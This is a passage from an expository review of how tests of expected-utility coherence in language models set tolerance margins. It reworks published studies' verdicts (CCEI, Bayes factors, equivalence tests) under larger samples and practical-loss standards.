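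A tester who reports that a system passed should also report what share of random choosers, and of choosers that follow plausible rival theories, would pass the same test at the same margin. If the rivals would pass nearly as often as an expected-utility maximiser, a pass is weak evidence that the system maximises expected utility.

### Perception

Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, interprets the CCEI as a limit on what a chooser can tell apart. The idea comes from the Weber–Fechner law in psychophysics, under which people can't distinguish two intensities of a stimulus unless their ratio exceeds some threshold. In Dziewulski's model, the chooser has a stable utility function but strictly prefers one bundle to another only if the difference in utility is large enough to notice. The noticeable difference is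 expressed as a factor λ, where the chooser always prefers a bundle scaled up by λ or more to the original. Dziewulski proves that the CCEI equals 1 divided by the smallest λ that can account for the choices. At a CCEI of 0.95, the chooser may overlook increases of up to about 5.3% in the size of a bundle.

He estimated these thresholds for 1,182 Dutch adults who had each made 25 portfolio choices. The median was 7.5% and the mean 18%, and a tenth of them needed a threshold of at least 48%. When he let the threshold vary between choices and took each person's average, the median fell to 0.5%. The size of a perceptual margin therefore depends heavily on whether one threshold has to cover a person's worst choice.

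These estimates can't justify a margin on their own, because they come from the same inconsistencies that the margin is meant to allow for. The tester needs to measure the threshold separately, for example by offering the system a choice between a bundle and the same bundle with 1% more of everything. If it reliably takes the larger one, the smallest difference it notices is probably no more than 1%, and Dziewulski's model then implies a CCEI of at least 0.99. A lower score would need another explanation, such as a failure to work out which bundle is best. A language model receives prices and quantities as exact text, so there is little reason to assume it overlooks differences of 5%.

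Echenique and colleagues used misperception of prices to set a threshold for their index e*. They supposed that a person might confuse the true prices with more variable ones and would run a statistical test to tell them apart. They then set the extra variability by fixing the probabilities of the test's two kinds of error. When the two probabilities added up to 70%, between 5% and 30% of the Dutch participants counted as inconsistent with expected utility, depending on how the total was divided between the two errors. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions are very sensitive to such assumptions.

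### Cost

Varian's distinction between statistical and economic significance suggests setting the margin at the largest loss someone will accept. For a chooser who cares only about average winnings, the $4,000 option in a common-ratio pair is worth $200 more than the alternative in the first problem and $50 more in the second. Five extra mistakes in every hundred choices therefore cost an average of $10 per query in the first problem and $2.50 in the second. Both amounts are 0.31% of the better option's value. To keep the loss below 0.1%, the tester would need a margin of 1.6 percentage points instead of five.

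These figures depend on the utility function. A chooser who is indifferent between the two options loses nothing by switching, whatever the gap. Varian similarly notes that purchases can be far from the predicted quantities and still give almost the same utility. The CCEI doesn't require assuming a particular utility function, but Echenique objects to reading it as wasted income. In his 2018 working paper, Dziewulski wrote that the index has an appealing economic interpretation as wasted wealth, but in the abstract of the published version he wrote that it lacks one.

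A firm that uses an AI system to spend its money can avoid much of this dispute by valuing the outcomes itself. It then measures how much worse the system's choices are for the firm, whatever the system's own utility function. Cost is the best of the four grounds because it connects the margin to a consequence someone can assess. It also makes the right margin depend on what the system is for.

### When small losses add up

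A loss that looks trivial in one choice may matter for a system that makes millions. Suppose a trading partner takes the system through a money-pump cycle and gains 0.1% of its wealth each time. After 1,000 cycles, the system keeps

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

of what it started with, so it has lost about 63%. At 5% per cycle, it would lose more than half its wealth in 14 cycles. To limit the total loss to 1% over n cycles, the loss per cycle must be no more than about 0.01/n, or 0.001% for 1,000 cycles. If the number of cycles is unlimited, only a loss of exactly zero is safe, which brings back the exact null hypothesis.

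This calculation assumes that the same wealth is at risk each time. If the system spends 1,000 separate budgets and wastes 0.1% of each, it wastes only 0.1% of the total. The trading partner must also know which offers produce the cycle, make them in the right order, and gain more than the trades cost to arrange. Sellers in ordinary markets don't arrange offers to exploit one buyer's inconsistencies, although a competitor might.

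The system must also keep falling for the same trick. A person would probably notice after a few rounds, but a language model that starts every session with no memory of earlier losses could repeat the cycle until an operator intervened.

A common-ratio violation leads to a sure loss only if the system reconsiders its choices along the way. Suppose it holds a 25% chance of $3,000 and pays a trader $1 to swap this for a 20% chance of $4,000. The trader runs the new gamble in two stages, with a 25% chance of reaching the second stage and then an 80% chance of winning. If the system reaches the second stage, it pays another $1 to swap the gamble for a sure $3,000. Over both stages, it has had the same 25% chance of $3,000 that it started with, minus the payments. A system that kept to its original plan would refuse the second swap.

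How much a system loses from its mistakes depends heavily on how it is used. The system in the earlier example, which wastes 20% of the money in a random 1% of budgets, loses 0.2% of its total spending if the budgets are separate. If it reinvests all its wealth every time, it makes about ten mistakes in 1,000 budgets, and ten losses of 20% remove 89% of its wealth. A trading partner who knows which budgets cause mistakes can do the same damage in ten trades. The next table gives the margins that would limit the total loss to 1%.

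| Use | Largest acceptable waste |
|---|---|
| Any number of separate budgets | 1% on average |
| 1,000 reinvestments of all wealth | 0.001% on average |
| 1,000,000 reinvestments of all wealth | 0.000001% on average |
| Trades with an exploiter, stopped by the operator after 100 | 0.01% on the worst trade |

A certificate for one of these uses therefore doesn't apply to the others. In the last row, the operator could also double the acceptable waste by checking after 50 trades instead of 100.

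Such narrow margins need very large tests. Suppose every mistake wastes 20% of the budget, and the system makes no mistakes on N test budgets drawn at random from the distribution it will face in use. By the earlier 3/N limit, its average waste is then at most 0.6/N, with 95% confidence. To certify that it will lose no more than 1% over n reinvestments, the tester needs 0.6/N to be at most 0.01/n, so N must be at least 60n, or 60 test budgets for every choice the system will make in use.

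### Reporting the verdict at every margin

Testers should record the margin and their reason for it before the first query, because someone who has seen the results can choose a margin that produces the desired verdict. They should also state the units, since "5%" could mean five percentage points of choice probability, 5% of each budget or a 5% change in relative prices. The index also matters. Far fewer of Dembo and colleagues' subjects scored above 0.95 for expected utility than on the CCEI, and Echenique and colleagues found that e* varied as much among people with a perfect CCEI as in the whole sample. For a worst-case score, testers should also record the number of choices and the kind of budgets.

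People who disagree about the margin can still use the same test if the tester reports the verdict at every margin. With a million queries per problem, the earlier system with observed shares of 70% and 69% passes the equivalence test at any margin above 1.1 percentage points, shows a material violation at any margin below 0.9, and gets no verdict in between. With the same shares but only 2,300 queries per problem, it passes at any margin above 3.2 points and gets no verdict below that. For a reader who needs a two-point margin, the larger test is enough to certify the system and the smaller one isn't.

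Reporting all these passes doesn't increase the risk of a false one, because they all come from the same 90% confidence interval. A false pass at any margin can occur only if the interval misses the true gap by lying too close to zero, which happens at most 5% of the time. Choosing the margin in advance still matters for the main verdict, because every system passes if the margin is wide enough.

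For choices from budgets, the tester can plot the pass rate at every cut-off, alongside the pass rates of random and rival choosers. Sippel drew such curves for real consumers and for random data. The two groups failed at similar rates at cut-offs of 0.95 and below, which Cox's result at 0.90 could not show by itself.

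## What standards have tests of language models used, and what did they find?

Published tests of language models have judged coherence by an index such as the CCEI, the share of decisions that satisfy an axiom, Bayes factors, statistical significance, or how accurately a fitted utility function predicts choices. Collecting a hundred times as many answers from the same models would reverse some of these verdicts but not others.

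### Indices

In an early study from 2023, which Andrews summarises, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, other people's welfare and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people score in comparable experiments. The choices involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. Andrews accepts that the tests had enough power for their purpose, but thinks richer settings may be more demanding. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen, in which giving a model a specialist role such as "biotechnology expert" made it substantially less consistent with GARP.

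The effect of more data on such an average depends on how the tester groups the choices. Suppose a system has a CCEI of 1 on 94% of its sets of budgets and 0.95 on the rest, for an average of 0.997. Adding more sets of the same size would leave the average unchanged. But if the tester joined a hundred sets into one, there would be a 99.8% chance of including at least one of the flawed sets. Because the CCEI is a worst-case index, the combined score would then be 0.95 or lower. With a cut-off of 0.99, the system would pass on the average but almost certainly fail on the combined set.

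*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* applies six indices to twelve models, none of which reasoned before choosing between portfolios. Every index runs from 0 to 1. All twelve models scored 1.000 for continuity and for monotonicity, meaning they always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. Four scored 1.000 for transitivity. The text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but the results table shows 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

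The scores were much lower for the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the first two, and measured how far this changed the log-odds between them. If D is the change, the index is

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

The index's lowest average was 0.122, for Gemma 4 31B, and its highest was 0.920, for Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.122, the odds between the first two portfolios change by a factor of about 15, and at 0.920 they change by about 17%. A trading partner or a user could therefore notice what the index measures, though Buchanan and Foster use it to compare models rather than to pass or fail them.

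Buchanan and Foster read the choice probabilities of the seven open-weight models directly, so collecting more answers to the same menus would not change those models' scores. It would tend to raise the scores of the models they had to sample. A model that picks each of the first two portfolios half the time and never picks the third has a true index of 1. With 50 answers to each menu, sampling error alone would lower its average score to about 0.84, and with 5,000 answers to about 0.98. The error is even larger when one option is chosen far more often than the other. A sampled model's low score may therefore be partly due to the sample size, but Gemma's 0.122 is not.

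Sampling error can also create apparent cycles. Buchanan and Foster queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models 25 times for each comparison in the transitivity test. A portfolio that a model picks 55% of the time will be picked less than half the time in about 31% of samples of 25, but almost never in a sample of 2,500. Claude 4.5 Haiku's score might therefore rise with more queries.

### Shares of decisions that satisfy the axioms

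*Sparks of Rationality* scores models by the proportion of their decisions that satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Some questions give the model a clear goal. Others leave the goal open and check only whether the answers form a coherent preference. Models from several families scored higher when they could write out their reasoning first. The paper concludes that using non-reasoning models in economic or game-theoretic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded", because they often fail basic requirements of rationality. It estimates utility functions only for reasoning models, in particular Qwen3-4B.

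Such a share settles on a fixed value as the number of decisions grows, so a hundred times as many decisions would make it more precise without pushing it towards failure. But that value can reflect both incoherence and ordinary noise. The logit maximiser that picks the $3,000 option 70% of the time in the first common-ratio problem and 55% in the second has preferences that satisfy independence exactly. Yet if a tester scores one answer to each problem, the two answers will match only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. With a quarter of the noise, the same preferences would produce matching answers 69% of the time.

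Reasoning could therefore raise a model's score by making its answers less random, without making its preferences more coherent. The evidence on Qwen3 is consistent with this. When it reasons, its choices between a sure amount and a gamble switch sharply where the sure amount equals the gamble's average payoff. To find out whether reasoning also makes preferences more coherent, a tester would need to query each problem many times and score the majority choices.

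The score also covers only some kinds of decision. Qwen3 showed strong ambiguity aversion when it chose between a 50% chance of winning and an unknown chance. Subjective expected utility doesn't allow a general preference for known odds, although a pessimistic belief about the unknown chance could explain these choices. Telling the model to adopt an emotion, or adding an emotional direction to its activations, modestly reduced its compliance with the axioms, and stronger interventions reduced it more.

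### Bayes factors

Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles. A typical question was a choice between a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. They presented every pair in both orders and in six formats, and ran each version with ten random seeds. This produced 60,000 answers, or 20 for each pair in each combination of model, gamble set and format.

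For each combination, they calculated two Bayes factors. One compared weak stochastic transitivity with a model that allows any choice probabilities, and the other compared a mixture of transitive rankings with that same model. They counted a factor above 3.16 as substantial support for transitivity, a factor below 0.316 as a violation, and anything in between as inconclusive. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors indicated a violation, and ten of those were against the mixture model. All 11 came from models tuned for chat or for following instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred in the format that wrote probabilities as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

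These Bayes factors can provide unlimited evidence against transitivity but only limited evidence for it. When the prior spreads probability evenly over all possible choice probabilities, the Bayes factor is

(posterior probability that transitivity holds) / (prior probability that it holds)

Five gambles form ten pairs, which gives 1,024 possible patterns of majority choice. Only 120 of them match a ranking of the gambles, so the prior probability of weak stochastic transitivity is 11.7%. The posterior probability can't exceed 100%, so the Bayes factor can't exceed about 8.5. The mixture model allows only about 5% of all combinations of choice probabilities, so its Bayes factor can't exceed about 20. Both factors can be arbitrarily close to zero.

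With a hundred times as many answers, a model well inside the permitted region would still pass, with a Bayes factor close to the limit. A model slightly outside it would probably move from an inconclusive result to a violation. As a simpler example with three gambles, suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 55% of the time. With 20 answers to each pair in these shares, the Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity is about 0.9, which is inconclusive. With 2,000 answers to each pair in the same shares, it is about 0.000015. Song and colleagues' cut-offs set how strong the evidence must be but no minimum size for a violation, so a model whose violation is trivial can still fail.

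The additional answers would also need new seeds. Song and colleagues reset the seed before every question, so running the same seeds again would only repeat the earlier answers. Their appendix lists one of the ten seeds twice. If the experiment did use it twice, each set of 20 answers contains only 18 separate draws.

Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of each pair, so a language model that always picked the first gamble would appear to choose each gamble exactly half the time. With 20 answers per pair, these frequencies produce a Bayes factor of about 19 in favour of the mixture model, so the language model would pass the test, as would one that chose at random. The answers from the base models, which had no chat or instruction tuning, consistently favoured the mixture model. Stable but varying preferences would explain this, but so would a position habit or random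 choice. Comparing the answers in the two orders would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Statistical significance

Helzner had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which of several insurance claims to investigate and, in a second task, choose between draws from urns, some of which had unknown contents. He collected about 300 choices at each of five temperatures for each model and task, or about 6,000 in total. He estimated the sensitivity parameter α, which measures how closely choices follow a fitted expected-utility ranking, and checked whether it fell as the temperature rose.

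The next table gives his estimates of the change in α per unit of temperature. The last column is a rough calculation of what would happen if a hundred times as many answers left the estimates unchanged and made the intervals one-tenth as wide.

| Model and task | Change in α | 90% interval | Probability of a fall | With 100 times as many answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 99% | over 99% |
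| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 98% | over 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 56% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 77% | over 99% |

Helzner found support for a fall in the two GPT-4o cases and called the two Claude cases inconclusive. The larger sample would support a fall in three of the four cases at a standard of 95%. He was right not to read the Claude results as evidence that temperature has no effect, because by his calculation the insurance test could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 or more, which is larger than the fall he found for GPT-4o on the same task.

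Besides measuring how α responds to temperature, Helzner checked whether the expected-utility model described the choices by comparing the data with simulations from the fitted model. For each of the 20 combinations of language model, task and temperature, he used three summary statistics, such as the average probability that the fitted model gave to the chosen option. All 60 p-values were between 0.32 and 0.66, so he found no evidence of systematic misfit.

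As in the conventional test of expected utility, failing to find a misfit counts as a pass. Helzner treats passing this check as necessary but not sufficient. The check is also lenient, because his model represents each claim or gamble by 32 numerical features and each task has only 30 items, so the model can attribute almost any beliefs about those items to the language model. A hundred times as many choices would make the check more sensitive, but a model this flexible might still fit a real departure from expected utility by attributing unusual beliefs to the language model.

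Buchanan and Foster tested models against an exact value. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have particular levels of risk aversion, then estimated those levels on menus they had not used in training.

| Target | Estimate | Standard error | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 13%, or 4.3 standard errors |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 1.3%, or 3.5 standard errors |

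They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. But those intervals extend only 1.96 standard errors from the estimates, and by their own figures both targets lie farther away than that, so both copies fail the exact test. The training still clearly worked well, especially for the second copy. An equivalence test would have accepted the first copy with any margin above about 18% of the target, and the second with any margin above about 2%. Those two percentages are more useful to someone deciding whether to use these models than either the claimed pass or the actual failure.

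### Predictive accuracy

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, fits utility functions to language models' stated choices among outcomes and lotteries over those outcomes. If a model follows expected utility, the utility its choices imply for a lottery equals the probability-weighted average utility of the lottery's possible results. With enough data, a significance test of this equality would reject almost any language model. Measuring the average size of the gap between the two values would avoid this problem. Random errors make the gap look larger than it is, so the measured gap would usually shrink as more answers were collected and then settle at its true value.

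Andrews says the results show that large models behave broadly in line with expected utility, but that the study doesn't test whether a model's beliefs and preferences fit together. He considers the strength of the original finding contested, and also cites *Incoherent values?* (2026), by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, which found substantial remaining incoherence. Both findings could be correct, because a model can have a small average gap and still fail seriously on some questions, and stress tests are designed to find those questions.

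Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the same kind of fitted utilities to predict choices left out of the fitting. They tested seven models in four domains. The outcomes were numbers of lives saved in three domains (people of different religions, people of different countries, and animals of different species) and political policies in the fourth. Each of the 28 fits used between 3,542 and 13,572 answers. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the left-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst cases, and every fit exceeded a threshold of 85%.

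None of these outcomes was a lottery, so high accuracy is evidence of a stable ranking but not much evidence about expected utility. Some comparisons were also easy, because a model that prefers saving more members of the same group will answer many questions consistently. The fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved. Average accuracy was 98.6% for religions, where the numbers went up to 1,000, but 92.1% for policies, which have no such natural order.

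Collecting a hundred times as many useful answers in these domains would be hard. The largest domain contained 168 outcomes, which form 14,028 pairs, or 28,056 questions if each pair is asked in both orders. Zhou and Ackerman had already asked a median of about 9,100 questions per fit. They set the temperature to zero, so repeating a question would usually produce the same answer. With more answers, the accuracy figures would probably change little, and all 28 fits would probably still exceed the threshold.

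#### A null result that more data could reverse

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences affect how well a model works. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that the best entry would lead a sponsor to fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the resulting texts without knowing which outcome each was written for.

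Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage. But text written under a direct instruction to try harder won 76.8% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that high-utility outcomes don't improve the quality of the work.

Their evidence instead supports the claim that any average improvement is small. If the win rate stayed at 51.2% with a hundred times as many comparisons in each of the same settings, the difference from 50% would be highly significant. The reported result would change from no effect to a definite effect, even though the models had behaved the same way. An equivalence test would avoid this reversal. The existing data imply a 90% interval of roughly 49.1% to 53.3%, so the average would count as equivalent to 50%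 with any margin above about 3.3 percentage points. More data at the same win rate would strengthen that conclusion.

### Did any study set a tolerance band?

None of the verdicts described here rests on an equivalence test or on a margin set in advance for deviations from expected utility. Zhou and Ackerman's 85% accuracy threshold comes closest, because it limits how often choices may depart from a fitted ranking. They present it as a sanity check before the main experiment, but it would also have worked as an equivalence margin. The lowest accuracy, 88.9%, occurred twice in the policy domain, which had 459 held-out pairs. Assuming the pairs are independent, a one-sided test rejects an accuracy of 85% or less (p ≈ 0.01).

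The other studies could have set margins in the units they already used. The margins in the table are only illustrations.

| Study | Possible margin |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | average waste of at most 1% of each budget |
| Buchanan and Foster | a plainly worse third option changes the odds by at most 10% |
| *Sparks of Rationality* | majority choices violate an axiom in at most 1% of decisions |
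| Song and colleagues | choice probabilities within two percentage points of the permitted region |
| *Utility Engineering* | average gap in lottery utilities of at most 2% of the utility range |

Some related work uses units closer to a practical loss. Andrews describes a 2025 study by Paleka and colleagues, who asked language models to forecast logically related events. They measured inconsistency by how much an adversary could certainly improve the forecasts, whatever happened, and found substantial violations even in models that reason at length. Andrews also cites Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, who showed in 2025 that traders can exploit models' inconsistent probabilities and cyclic preferences. A tester could set a margin for either kind of loss by asking how much a user would accept.

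Andrews wrote in August 2026 that revealed-preference tests of subjective expected utility on data from language models "appear not to exist". The studies described here are consistent with that. Chen and colleagues tested only GARP. Helzner assumed a particular expected-utility model with noise and estimated its parameters, but did not check whether any expected-utility maximiser could have made the choices. Andrews made the claim cautiously, and newer work may already have made it out of date.
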